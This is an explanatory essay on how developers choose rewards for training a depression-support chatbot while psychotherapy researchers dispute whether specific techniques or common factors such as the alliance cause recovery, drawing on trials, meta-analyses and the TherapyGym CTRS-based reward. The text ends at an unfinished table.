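# Choosing what to reward when experts disagree about what causes benefit: the case of psychotherapy

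## What does it mean to reward benefit when its cause is disputed?

Developers train AI systems partly by reward, a number that training pushes the system to increase. A developer who wants a system to help people has to decide what earns a high reward, and that decision depends on a belief about what helps. Psychotherapy researchers have argued about what helps patients since 1936. Some credit the techniques particular to each therapy, while others credit the features that all good therapies share, such as a trusting relationship and a believable explanation of the patient's trouble. Anyone who trains a chatbot to support people with depression therefore has to choose a reward while experts disagree about what makes patients better.

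Suppose a woman who has been depressed for two months writes to such a chatbot that she has cancelled on her friends again and that they must be sick of her. The chatbot answers that this sounds lonely and exhausting, and asks what the past weeks have been like. Two experienced clinicians grade the reply. One practises cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches patients to test their gloomy conclusions, and gives it a low mark because the chatbot did not address a belief the woman could check. The other thinks people recover mainly because someone understands them and they come to trust that person, and gives it a high mark. Both clinicians read the reply carefully and want her to be less depressed by spring, but they disagree about what will achieve that.

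Real experts use the kind of reasoning in this invented case. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists grade chatbot replies about mental health and then interviewed them. One explained that empathy and practical next steps mattered most because they "determine whether someone actually seeks help", so a claim about cause and effect influenced the marks.

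### How a score changes a language model

Given a message, a language model assigns probabilities to many possible replies. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines a policy as a function from each situation to a probability distribution over actions. For a chatbot, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply, so the policy is the model's way of responding across conversations. In each round of training, software samples several replies from the policy, each reply receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

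Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm, uses each reply's score relative to the scores of the other replies to the same message. Here are four replies to the woman above, with made-up scores between 0 and 1 from the two clinicians.

| Sampled reply | CBT clinician | Against average | Other clinician | Against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says it sounds lonely, asks about the past weeks | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
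| Asks what evidence she has that her friends are sick of her | 0.9 | +0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Offers tips on sleep and exercise | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Tells her to cheer up | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Training on the CBT clinician's scores makes the model ask for evidence more often and offer plain sympathy less. Training on the other clinician's scores does the opposite. Both make the model say "cheer up" less often. The two clinicians agree on a lot, so the choice between them matters only where their rankings differ. Real CBT therapists also value sympathy, so the actual gap is narrower than the one in the table. The algorithm uses only the scores, and over thousands of rounds even a slight preference in them becomes a regular pattern in the model's responses.

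No clinician can score every reply in such a loop, so developers use a second model, called a reward model, to produce the scores. Lambert describes training one on people's choices between pairs of replies, or prompting an existing language model with grading instructions. The people who make those choices or write those instructions build whatever theory of recovery they hold into the reward model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes more than 170 clinicians who did some mix of rating the models' replies, advising on the approach and writing ideal replies, which requires some opinion about how replies affect people.

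### Why the score is seldom the benefit itself

It is hard to skip the theories and score each reply by how much good it did, because depression lifts over weeks or months, while training requires scores right away. One psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues said, "There's no blood test for a good response." Another pointed out that telling someone they are doing fine may feel supportive now and delay treatment for years.

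Even a developer willing to wait for the result would struggle to tell whether one reply had helped the woman, because it is a small event among hundreds. She might improve because she found a new job, because she started medication, or because her episode had run its course.

Training a therapy chatbot can also take a very large number of conversations. For *TherapyGym*, Huang, Chbeir and colleagues (2026) built 13,093 patient profiles and sampled several complete dialogues for each during training. At four dialogues per profile, a single pass would take over 52,000 conversations. Using real patients on that scale would mean managing risk, obtaining consent and repeatedly exposing people to a half-trained model, so the researchers had a language model play the patients. Simulated patients can express relief, but they have no depression, so their responses can't directly measure recovery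 from it.

So developers usually reward a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the benefit they want.

### Process, outcome and the causal claim

A process reward scores what the model does, such as acknowledging a feeling or questioning a thought. An outcome reward scores what happens to the person, such as a fall on the PHQ-9, a nine-question self-report of depressive symptoms. Health researchers have long drawn this distinction. *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care*, first published in 1966, called outcomes such as recovery and survival the "ultimate validators" of care (Donabedian, 2005). But outcomes depend on much besides the care, and some take decades to show. Assessors therefore often look at the process instead, such as how the doctor took the history, which tests the doctor ordered, and how competently the surgeon operated.

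The terms "outcome" and "process" also became familiar in machine learning, through work on mathematics. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the outcome reward as 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 if it does not, and the process reward as the sum of scores for the intermediate steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two by having reward models pick the best of 500 candidate solutions. The model trained on step-by-step marks picked better than those trained on results.

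That finding is weak support for process rewards in therapy. A competent reader can check a step in a proof by logic, but whether questioning a sad thought is a good step depends on what it does to the patient, and a reader can't determine that from the transcript. The marks given by the judge in *TherapyGym*, itself a language model, are a process reward because they measure how skilfully the chatbot practised CBT, not what became of the patient. Someone used to mathematics might mistake them for an outcome reward, because the judge reads a whole ten-turn dialogue and gives its marks at the end.

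Donabedian (1987) stated in *Commentary on Some Studies of the Quality of Care* that process and outcome measures both depend on "the validity of the assumed causal linkage" between process and outcome. If the link is invalid, neither can serve as a measure of quality. A developer who rewards the chatbot for questioning people's thoughts, in order to help them, is therefore assuming that more questioning will leave them less depressed than they would otherwise have been. This causal claim has to be about the effect of changing the chatbot's behaviour, because training changes that behaviour. It is not enough that sessions full of such questions tend to go well, since patients who already feel better may be easier to question.

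Quality measures in medicine can rest on untested links of this kind. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* gives the example of scanning the liver before colon cancer surgery. The scan could count as a mark of quality because it was standard care, but no randomised trial had examined whether it was useful. When the evidence is indirect, clinicians may also interpret it differently from the panel that wrote the indicator.

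A developer who drops the checklist and asks an overseer which reply seems best still relies on a causal claim. *MONA* (2025) describes, as one option, an overseer who approves an action by predicting whether it would help make progress towards the goal. The causal claim is then part of the overseer's forecast, where it is harder to inspect than in a checklist. The exception is conduct that a developer rewards for its own sake, not as a proxy for benefit. For example, a developer might want a chatbot to be open about being an AI whether or not this helps patients, and rewarding that openness requires no causal claim.

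### Four reasons why raters disagree

When two raters give the same reply different marks, one of them may have been careless or tired, and might have marked it differently on another day. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls this noise and attributes it to inattention, unclear guidelines and errors, which one can usually find and fix. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds raters who have no preference but answer because the task requires it. Their marks are liable to change if they are asked again.

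Or the raters may want different things. One psychiatrist in the study by Jafari and colleagues gave a high mark for boundaries only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the reply did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help. The researchers call this a value disagreement, which seems mostly right. Still, the strict rater's stated reason was that a chatbot cannot know how isolated a user is or whom the user might consult. That is partly a prediction about harm, and actual disagreements tend to mix values and predictions in this way.

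Raters can also define improvement differently even when they share general values. Donabedian's 1966 paper gives the example of fixing a congenitally dislocated hip in a certain position. Doctors considered this good medicine, and for white patients it was, but the same result could be crippling for a Navajo patient who spent much of the day on the floor or in the saddle. In depression, one clinician may count a lower PHQ-9 score as improvement and another a return to work and friends. They could agree about every effect of a reply and still disagree about which reply was better.

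The remaining reason, and the subject here, is that raters have different beliefs about causes, as the two clinicians in the opening case do. One way to distinguish this reason from the others is to imagine an oracle that reliably reveals what each possible reply would lead to in the woman's life. The two clinicians would no longer disagree, but raters with different values or definitions of improvement still would, and careless raters would still make mistakes.

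Research on rater disagreement often doesn't separate causal beliefs from values. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* counts all disagreement that comes from raters' personal beliefs and experience as signal, and Jafari and colleagues describe the differences among their psychiatrists as normative. This is reasonable for values, since each side may have a legitimate view worth preserving, but it fits causal beliefs badly. If asking for evidence would help the woman more than sympathy would, the clinician who ranked sympathy higher is mistaken about what would help her, and if the two replies would help her equally, both clinicians are mistaken.

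Developers commonly respond to disagreement by hiring more raters and averaging their scores. Averaging reduces noise because errors in opposite directions cancel. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the average of n scores has a standard error of 1/√n points, which is 0.2 with 25 raters and 0.1 with 100. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional-support replies, averages two experts' scores partly for this reason.

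Suppose 60% of raters hold the CBT clinician's theory and give the sympathetic reply a 2 out of 5, while 40% hold the other theory and give it a 5. With ten thousand raters, the average will be very close to 3.2. If they are recruited from a training programme where the proportions are reversed, it will be very close to 3.8. The reply and its effect on the woman are the same in both cases, so the difference reflects only how popular each theory is among the raters. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, separates systematic from random variation, and averaging removes only the random part. Averaging doesn't remove differences in values or definitions either, but on those questions the number of people who hold each view may have some authority, as it does in a vote. On a question of cause, that number has no more authority than the evidence behind the raters' opinions.

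### Notation

The situation x includes the person and the conversation so far, and y is the reply. The true benefit U(x, y) is how much better off the person ends up because of that reply, under whatever definition of improvement the developer has chosen. Nobody observes U during training. T1 is the theory that specific ingredients, the techniques particular to a therapy, cause the benefit. T2 is the theory that common factors cause it. A developer who believed T1 would build the reward R1, and one who believed T2 would build R2. The two clinicians' scores in the table are small samples of these rewards. For a policy π, U(π), R1(π) and R2(π) are averages over the situations the model encounters. Training on R1 raises R1(π), but the developer cares about U(π).

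R1 can differ from U because T1 is false, or because T1 is true but R1 measures poorly what T1 calls for, as when a judge credits the chatbot for using the word "evidence" without questioning anything. Clearer rubrics and better judges help only with the second problem. T1 and T2 may also not be the only possibilities, since U could depend on techniques for some patients and on the relationship for others, or on something that neither theory mentions.

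## What do psychotherapy researchers disagree about, and why has the evidence not settled it?

Hundreds of randomised trials have shown that psychotherapy relieves depression, anxiety and several other disorders, but researchers disagree about which parts of it cause the improvement. A trial that compares therapy with a waiting list tests the whole treatment, so it can show that therapy helps but not why. In *The Role of Common Factors in Psychotherapy Outcomes*, Cuijpers, Reijnders and Huibers (2019) reviewed decades of attempts to find out why and concluded that nobody knows whether therapies work through their own techniques, through what they have in common, or through both.

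In 1936, the American psychologist Saul Rosenzweig noted that therapies with very different theories seemed to get similar results. *Psychotherapy: A World of Meanings* quotes him questioning whether "the factors alleged to be operating" in a therapy were the ones that actually operated. He compared the situation to the race in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* that ends when the Dodo declares everyone a winner. Psychologists now use the term "Dodo bird verdict" for the claim that all therapies work about equally well.

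Jerome Frank's 1961 book *Persuasion and Healing* described what successful therapies might share: a working relationship, an explanation that makes the treatment credible, a structured set of procedures or rituals, and a healing setting. The psychologist Lester Luborsky later tallied trials comparing therapies and reported in 1975 that most had ended in ties. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) recounts that Luborsky thought the alliance, the working relationship between patient and therapist, grew in two phases. The patient first comes to see the therapist as a warm and capable source of help, and later commits to the work of therapy. Also in the 1970s, Edward Bordin defined the alliance as an emotional bond, agreement on the goals of therapy, and agreement on its tasks.

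In *The Dodo Bird, The Archbishop, and The Squirrel*, Sanders (2026) still calls the verdict controversial ninety years after Rosenzweig's paper, although researchers have run many meta-analyses (which pool the results of multiple trials) to settle it.

### What each side believes

Supporters of specific ingredients think that a disorder involves an identifiable fault and that a therapy works by correcting it. For depression, their best-known example is Aaron Beck's theory. *On the Road to Personalized Psychotherapy* (Huibers, Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues, 2021) summarises it as follows. A depressed person holds lasting negative beliefs about herself, her world and her future. Stressful events activate these beliefs, which then produce gloomy thoughts and low mood. CBT relieves the depression by changing the thoughts. A CBT therapist treating the woman who thinks her friends are sick of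 her would ask what evidence she has, and might suggest that she ring one of them and see what happens. If Beck is right, she recovers because she stops believing that her friends are sick of her.

Even people who accept this have not settled what CBT does to the underlying beliefs. It might change them, make them less active for a time, or leave them intact and teach the patient to counter them. Her risk of relapse depends on which of these happens, and Huibers and colleagues find the evidence for all three weak.

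Bruce Wampold calls this general approach the medical model and opposes a contextual model to it. In his account, which Cuijpers and colleagues set out, patient and therapist first form a basic bond, enough to let them work together. Therapy then helps by three pathways:

- **The real relationship.** The patient has an honest, personal connection with someone who cares. Wampold thinks this heals in itself, especially for people with few good relationships.
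- **Expectation.** The therapist explains how the trouble arose and what the patient can do about it, and she begins to hope that she can cope.
- **Specific ingredients.** The techniques strengthen that hope, and they also get the patient to do something healthy, such as repairing a friendship or taking a kinder view of herself.

On this view, the woman might recover because her therapist understood her, because she finally had an explanation for her withdrawal, and because the phone call put her back in touch with a friend.

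So Wampold thinks techniques have some use, and a therapist who only sympathised would fall short of his model too. The clinician who preferred the sympathetic reply in the opening example holds a simplified version of T2. The disagreement is about whether the particular technique matters. *Does Disclosure About the Common Factors Affect Laypersons' Opinions* quotes Wampold and his co-author Zac Imel's requirements for an effective treatment. The patient must accept its rationale, the therapist must believe in it, and it must include actions that lead to "some health-promoting change". The requirements do not specify which actions. If the therapist replaced questioning the patient's beliefs with another activity that met these requirements, Wampold would expect about the same recovery. Someone who accepts Beck's theory would expect a worse one, unless the new activity also changed the beliefs.

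Some researchers have tried to divide the credit for improvement into percentages. In 1992, the psychotherapy researcher Michael Lambert published a pie chart attributing 30% of improvement to common factors, 15% to specific techniques, 15% to placebo effects and 40% to events outside therapy. He based these figures on his impression of the literature, though clinicians often cite them as a finding. In 2012, Cuijpers and colleagues estimated the shares from trials of supportive counselling for depression, and got about 50% for common factors, 17% for specific ones and 33% for what happens without therapy. They caution against relying on these numbers too, because the gap between counselling and other therapies depended heavily on which therapy the trial researchers favoured.

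Sigal Zilcha-Mano's *Almost 90 Years of Common Factors* (2025) objects to the division between common and specific factors. It argues that a factor is common or specific depending on how a treatment uses it. If a patient arrives able to trust people, the therapist can rely on that trust while working on something else, and the alliance is a common factor. If a patient has great difficulty with relationships, the therapist may make that difficulty the target of treatment, repairing each rupture between the two of them as it happens. Therapists have manuals for this, and in such a treatment the alliance is a specific ingredient.

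Zilcha-Mano therefore separates a patient's starting level of a factor from how much it changes during therapy. The two can relate to outcome in opposite ways. In one study, patients who started with less insight into their relationships benefited more, and so did patients whose insight grew more. A researcher who mixed the two measures might find no relationship. Cuijpers and colleagues consider this separation a step forward in alliance research, but the alliance studies that use it are observational and cannot prove causation. If Zilcha-Mano is right, the choice between T1 and T2 depends on the patient, since some people need a therapist to work on trust and others only need trust to be present.

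### Do therapies really come out equal?

The Dodo bird verdict holds up fairly well for depression but not for some other disorders. The table gives pooled results that Cuijpers and colleagues collected. The differences are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the therapy named first did better.

| Disorder | Therapies compared | Number of comparisons | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
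| Depression | CBT and all others | 41 | −0.01 | −0.10 to 0.08 |
| Depression | CBT and supportive therapy | 16 | 0.10 | −0.06 to 0.25 |
| Depression | Non-directive support and all others | 30 | −0.20 | −0.32 to −0.08 |
| Eating disorders | CBT and all others | 11 | 0.31 | 0.16 to 0.46 |
| Post-traumatic stress | Trauma-focused CBT and all others | 10 | 0.48 | 0.14 to 0.83 |
| Post-traumatic stress | CBT and EMDR | 11 | −0.43 | −0.86 to −0.01 |

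In eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing (EMDR), patients recall a trauma while following a moving object with their eyes. For social anxiety, one analysis found cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) 0.56 standard deviations more effective than psychodynamic therapy, which explores inner conflicts and past relationships.

Supporters of common factors reply that many of these comparisons were unfair. Researchers who want to show that their own therapy works sometimes compare it with one that nobody intends to succeed. Wampold therefore counts only "bona fide" therapies, which are based on psychological principles, described in published manuals or books, and delivered by trained therapists. A 1998 meta-analysis found CBT better than other therapies for depression, but when Wampold and colleagues looked separately at the bona fide alternatives in 2002, CBT no longer did better. This objection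 does not apply everywhere, because CBT and EMDR are both bona fide treatments for post-traumatic stress.

The other reply concerns researcher allegiance, a researcher's belief that one therapy and its theory are superior. A review of 29 meta-analyses found a correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and outcome, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.54 standard deviations. That is larger than any difference in the table. Nobody is certain how allegiance works. The favoured therapy might get more sessions or better-supervised therapists, or the trial might have weak safeguards against bias, such as assessors who know which treatment each patient received. Some evidence suggests that allegiance matters only in trials with weak safeguards. Part of the correlation may not reflect bias, since a researcher can come to prefer a therapy because it did well in earlier trials. Allegiance is a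 good reason to doubt a reported difference, but researchers have not checked it across all these meta-analyses, so we can't assume it accounts for the differences.

Findings that two therapies work equally well are also open to doubt, because most trials are too small to detect a realistic difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations, a trial needs about 15.7/d² patients in each group. The smallest difference that matters to depressed patients is roughly 0.24, which requires about 274 patients per group, or 548 in total. In the 46 trials Cuijpers and colleagues examined of CBT against another therapy for depression, the average trial had 52 patients, enough to detect only a difference of 0.79 or larger. The largest trial had 178 patients and could detect a difference of 0.42.

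Pooling many small trials helps. The narrow interval in the table's top row rules out a large average difference if the trials behind it are sound, but many aren't. Only 22% of 289 trials of psychotherapy for adult depression had a low risk of bias, and even a meta-analysis has too few patients to detect small differences if it includes only trials of that quality.

### Why a tie would not reveal the cause

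Suppose better trials confirmed that CBT and interpersonal therapy, which works on relationships and social roles, are equally effective. Patients given either therapy would score six points lower on the PHQ-9 than untreated patients. At least three explanations would fit this result.

Three different explanations would produce the same average of six points in both groups. The relationship with the therapist might account for all six points. The relationship might instead do nothing, while changed beliefs produce the six points in one group and better friendships produce them in the other. Or half the patients might respond only to CBT and the other half only to interpersonal therapy, each by twelve points. A chatbot trained only to be warm would deliver six points in the first case and nothing in the other two. In the third case, a system that could tell the two kinds of patient apart would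 get twelve points, twice the average for either therapy alone.

Treatments for depression could plausibly reach the same result by different routes, because depression affects thinking, activity and relationships together. Thinking less harshly of herself may lead a patient to go out more, or the reverse. Huibers and colleagues describe an ongoing dispute about which route CBT takes. Behavioural activation, the part of CBT that gets patients to do more, seems to work as well as the full treatment. Some researchers infer that CBT must work entirely through behaviour. Huibers and colleagues answer that both treatments could work by changing negative thoughts, since activity can change thoughts.

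Some evidence also suggests that different patients need different therapies. The STEP-D trial in Maastricht assigned 182 depressed patients to CBT or interpersonal therapy, and the two therapies worked about equally well on average. The researchers then used what they knew about each patient at the start to predict which therapy would suit that patient better. The predicted gap between the two therapies averaged 8.9 points on the Beck Depression Inventory, which runs from 0 to 63. No patient went through both treatments from the same starting point, so this gap could not be measured directly. If the predictions are accurate, the similar averages hid large differences in how individual patients respond to the two therapies.

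### Do patients who get more of an ingredient improve more?

Researchers have also measured what happens in therapy and correlated it with how much patients improve. If specific techniques cause recovery, patients should improve more when their therapists use the prescribed techniques (adherence) and use them skilfully (competence). Webb, DeRubeis and Barber (2010), in *Therapist adherence/competence and treatment outcome*, found almost no correlation between either one and improvement. DeRubeis had published evidence that changes in thinking drive recovery in CBT, so allegiance is an unlikely explanation for the result.

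Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, pooled 62 studies and again found no significant effect of adherence, but a small one for competence. The table shows these results alongside the alliance correlation from Flückiger and colleagues. The last column is the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in outcome associated with the ingredient.

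| Ingredient | Meta-analysis | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adherence | Webb and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.04% |
| Adherence | Power and colleagues | 0.06 | 0.4% |
| Competence | Webb and colleagues | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| Competence | Power and colleagues | 0.17 | 2.9% |
| Alliance | Flückiger and colleagues | 0.278 | 7.7% |

The correlation of 0.17 for competence comes from studies that treat every patient as independent, even though each therapist sees several patients. Some therapists get better results for other reasons, such as their manner with people. If judges also rate those therapists as more competent, the correlation overstates the effect of competence. In the seven studies that took account of which therapist treated each patient, the correlation was 0.03. But those studies had only 517 patients, and the 95% interval runs from −0.15 to 0.21, so they can't distinguish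 a true correlation of 0.17 from zero.

The evidence for competence is stronger in CBT. Power and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis of seven CBT studies that found a correlation between competence and outcome of 0.24 overall and 0.38 for depression. They also report a correlation of 0.23 for "integrity", which is meant to combine adherence, competence and a clear difference from other therapies. But that figure comes from three studies that took account of the therapist, and researchers define integrity differently.

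Low correlations between therapists' use of a technique and patients' outcomes can also arise when the technique matters a great deal but its use hardly varies. Trial organisers train and supervise their therapists until they all do much the same thing, and the small differences that remain may not predict which patients improve most. A chatbot early in training varies far more than supervised therapists do, so a correlation near zero among therapists doesn't show that teaching the chatbot these techniques would be pointless.

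Bergvall, Linde and colleagues (2024), in *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, tried to avoid some of these problems at two ordinary clinics in Stockholm. A therapist can look skilful because the patient is easy to treat, so the researchers had all 29 therapists conduct a session with an actor who played the same patient each time, with panic attacks and depression. Experts scored the recordings on a 12-item scale of CBT skill from 0 to 72. Scores ranged from 28 to 54, and about three quarters of the therapists passed the threshold of 36. To measure adherence, other experts rated the fifth session with each real patient, and patients and therapists gave their own ratings at the end.

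The 85 patients improved considerably, with their average PHQ-9 score falling from 14.6 to 8.8. Competence did not predict who improved, and adherence had only negligible links with improvement. The alliance did not predict improvement either, so the results support neither side. But only 23 of the therapists treated patients in the study, and each had a single competence score, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Patients and therapists also did not agree about how closely the therapist had kept to CBT, which suggests that at least one of these groups measures adherence badly.

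### Does a good alliance cause improvement, or follow from it?

The alliance has the largest correlation with outcome and by far the most research, with 295 studies of more than 30,000 patients. Flückiger and colleagues found that this correlation did not differ significantly between CBT and other therapies. It was almost the same, at 0.275, in treatment by internet, e-mail, video or phone.

Improvement can itself produce a good alliance. A woman who has been sleeping better since the second week is likely to think well of her therapist, whatever made her sleep better. The correlation between alliance and outcome is 0.22 when researchers measure the alliance in the first five sessions and 0.30 when they measure it near the end. This increase is what we would expect if improvement strengthens the alliance, but measurements made close together also tend to agree more.

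Flückiger and colleagues tested this explanation with 66 studies that reported the correlation both with and without adjusting for factors such as how ill patients were at the start and how much they had improved early on. The adjustment lowered the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22, so early improvement seems to account for little of it. But researchers can adjust only for what they measured. For example, someone who gets on easily with people may like her therapist and also have friends who help her recover.

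Studies that follow the same patient from session to session can remove stable differences like that one, and several have found that the alliance improves before symptoms ease. On this basis, Flückiger and colleagues, who include Wampold, call the alliance a moderate causal factor, in the sense used for studies that follow people over time. They accept that this evidence falls short of an experiment, but think an experiment is impossible because nobody can ethically assign patients to a poor alliance. Cuijpers and colleagues think one may be possible, with therapists in one group keeping the alliance steady while those in another work to strengthen it. This would be difficult, but nobody would have to treat patients badly.

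In the table, the relationship has the highest correlation and technique the lowest. Cuijpers and colleagues reject using such numbers to rank the factors, because correlations cannot show how much each one contributes to recovery.

### Trials that remove one component

Component trials test causes more directly by changing the treatment. A dismantling trial randomly assigns patients to a full therapy or to the same therapy with one component removed. An additive trial randomly assigns them to a therapy with or without an added component. If the trial was sound and the groups' outcomes differ, the component caused the difference.

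Component studies have had mixed results so far. Ahn and Wampold pooled 27 of them in 2001 and found no significant effect of the components. A 2013 review of 66 studies also found no significant effect when researchers removed a part, but it found a small benefit when they added one. The benefit looked larger at follow-up, though a reanalysis did not reproduce the long-term effect. Cuijpers and colleagues then pooled 16 studies of depression and found that full treatments beat those with a part missing by 0.21 standard deviations.

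Detecting a difference of 0.21 requires about 356 patients in each group, or some 700 in total, by the formula given earlier. All but one of the studies that removed or added a part had at most a fifth of the patients they needed, and most comparisons had less than a tenth. Trials this small usually miss small effects, so it is not surprising that they keep finding no difference. The exception added training in emotion regulation to CBT for depression, and patients who got the training did better. Three other studies found that behavioural activation added to the benefit of questioning thoughts. These results favour specific ingredients, but only one of the 16 studies had a low risk of bias.

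Pooling trials that remove different components can also hide the ones that matter. Suppose that two components out of ten each improve outcomes by 0.4 standard deviations and the other eight have no effect. The pooled effect is 0.08, which looks like evidence that components don't matter, even though a therapy without those two would be much less effective. Progress depends on larger trials that test several components separately, as the RESiLIENT trial of smartphone CBT later did.

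### An experiment with warmth

*Components of placebo effect* (Kaptchuk, Kelley and colleagues, 2008) is the best-known experiment on the common-factors side, though it did not involve psychotherapy. It randomly assigned 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome, a long-lasting condition of abdominal pain and disturbed digestion, to one of three groups for three weeks.

One group stayed on a waiting list. A second group got sham acupuncture twice a week, with needles that retract into the handle instead of piercing the skin. At its first meeting, which lasted under five minutes, the practitioner explained that the study did not allow conversation. A third group got the same sham treatment after a 45-minute first meeting in which the practitioner was warm and friendly, listened actively, expressed empathy, paused for 20 seconds of thoughtful silence, and spoke confidently about good results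 with other patients. The researchers did not let practitioners offer CBT, relaxation training or education about the condition.

After three weeks, 28% of patients on the waiting list reported adequate relief, compared with 44% with the brief manner and 62% with the warm one. On a symptom scale from 0 to 500, the average improvement was 30, 42 and 82 points, respectively. Because patients were randomly assigned, an easy temperament or early improvement can't explain the gap between the sham groups, though either could explain a correlation between alliance and outcome.

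The experiment does not establish T2 for depression. The extra conversation combined empathy with more time, more attention and a promise of success, so we can't tell which of them helped. *When Your Doctor “Gets It” and “Gets You”* notes that the practitioners conveyed competence as well as warmth. At six weeks, 84% of the patients in the warm group thought the acupuncture was real, compared with 56% in the other sham group, so expectation may explain much of the benefit. The practitioners in the comparison group barely spoke to their patients, which made them easier to outperform than an ordinary, polite therapist. Patients also judged their own relief, and the researchers chose the condition partly because it responds well to placebos.

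### What a mechanism has to satisfy

Researchers want more than a correlation before they call something a mechanism of change. They usually begin by testing for a mediator, a measurement that statistically accounts for a treatment's effect. For negative beliefs to count as a mediator of CBT's effect on depression, CBT must reduce both depression and negative beliefs more than the comparison does. Patients whose beliefs change more must also improve more, and the effect of CBT on depression must shrink when the analysis holds the change in beliefs constant.

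Beliefs could pass all four tests and still not be the cause. They might improve because the depression has lifted, or because better sleep helps both mood and thinking. Cuijpers et al. and Huibers et al. therefore use criteria from the psychologist Alan Kazdin, which require a mechanism to have a plausible theory, consistent results and the four kinds of evidence below.

| What researchers must show | Changed beliefs, for specific ingredients | The alliance, for common factors |
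|---|---|---|
| The factor changes before the symptoms do | Some studies, but not all | Some studies, but not all |
| More of the factor brings more benefit | Little research | Little research |
| Changing the factor by experiment changes the outcome | One older experiment, indirectly | None in psychotherapy |
| No third cause explains both | Not excluded | Not excluded |

Evidence on time order supports the two sides about equally. DeRubeis and a colleague found that some CBT patients improve suddenly after a session in which their thinking changed substantially. Another study traced a chain from the therapist's use of cognitive methods, to changed thoughts in that session, to less depression by the next. Session-to-session studies of the alliance provide similar evidence for the other side. The STEP-D researchers measured both kinds of factor repeatedly, including negative attitudes, rumination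 and the alliance, and found no time order for any of them.

It is also hard to tell whether changing beliefs causes improvement, because beliefs improve even in treatments that never target them. A meta-analysis of 26 studies found that CBT generally changed negative thinking no more than other psychotherapies or antidepressants did, except on one questionnaire. The data fit both the view that every treatment works by changing beliefs and the view that negative beliefs are a symptom that fades along with the rest.

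The experimental evidence that changing beliefs helps patients comes from an older study, in which attempts to change patients' thoughts reduced negative thinking and depression more than attempts to explore those thoughts. This supports the technique more directly than the mechanism, because the researchers could control what the therapist did but not what the patients believed. Component trials have the same limit. It matters less to a developer, because training also changes only what the chatbot does. On the other side of the debate, Kaptchuk and colleagues changed the practitioner's behaviour and found a clear effect, but they studied a different illness and used a fake treatment.

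The requirement to exclude a third cause is the hardest to meet, because an observational study can never measure everything that might affect a patient's recovery as well as her alliance or beliefs. Cuijpers and colleagues think that common and specific factors probably both contribute, in combinations too complicated for a simple model, but they found no factor of either kind that met all the criteria. Huibers and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2021.

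## What would each theory tell a developer to reward?

A developer who believes that CBT techniques cause recovery can reward a chatbot for scoring higher on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), which CBT trainers already use to grade therapists. Huang and colleagues did this in *TherapyGym*, using a language model to score the chatbot.

### Turning a rating form into a number

Each training conversation starts from a profile of an invented patient. The profile gives the patient's history, core beliefs such as being worthless or unlovable, the thoughts these beliefs trigger in a particular situation, and ways of coping. The chatbot and the simulated patient take five turns each, which the researchers consider roughly equal to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy.

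The judge, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then marks 11 skills from 0 to 6, following the CTRS's descriptions of what earns each mark. It also records whether the chatbot committed any of four safety violations: giving advice about medication, or failing to address a crisis, abuse, or serious trouble functioning in daily life. The reward for a dialogue d uses nine of the 11 skills:

R(d) = s₁/6 + s₂/6 + … + s₉/6 − 0.1v

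Here s₁ to s₉ are the nine marks and v is the number of violations. A chatbot that scored 3 on every skill but ignored a crisis would get 9 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 4.4. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares four dialogues with the same patient and gives equal credit to all the chatbot's words in a dialogue, so if a dialogue scores well, its clumsy questions become more likely along with its good ones.

By this formula, one extra point on one skill adds 0.17 to the reward, which more than offsets the penalty for a violation. (Elsewhere, the paper describes the reward as a weighted average, which would make violations count for more.) Still, by the judge's count, the average rate of the four violations fell from 0.38 to 0.13 when the researchers trained with this small penalty. It rose to 0.43 when they trained without it, even though CBT scores improved.

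The main run used 17,920 dialogues, took less than five hours and cost about $700. Two CBT-trained clinicians then rated 20 dialogues from the model before training and 20 from after, without knowing which were which. On a scale from 0 to 1, average skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. On the CTRS's own scale, where 3 means satisfactory, skill rose from about 0.9 to 3.4. Both clinicians were co-authors, but an outside clinician who rated ten sessions of each kind saw a similar rise, from 0.19 to 0.69. When the researchers inserted CBT jargon into dialogues, the judge did not score them higher.

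The training made the chatbot much better at what CBT trainers look for. The experiment did not measure patients' symptoms, and Huang and colleagues state that their results do not establish clinical effectiveness. Among human therapists, competence correlates at best modestly with patients' recovery, so the chatbot's higher marks are weak evidence that it would help patients more.

The simulated patients are also based on a theory. Each profile follows Beck's account of depression, so a chatbot that looks for a belief behind the patient's mood will always find one. The training includes no patients whose low mood has another cause.

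### What the nine skills measure

The researchers dropped two of the CTRS's 11 skills from the reward because clinicians agreed too little about them. The table shows all 11, with the clinicians' average marks before and after training for the nine the researchers kept. Agreement is measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Skill | What earns a high mark | Agreement | Before | After |
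|---|---|---|---|---|
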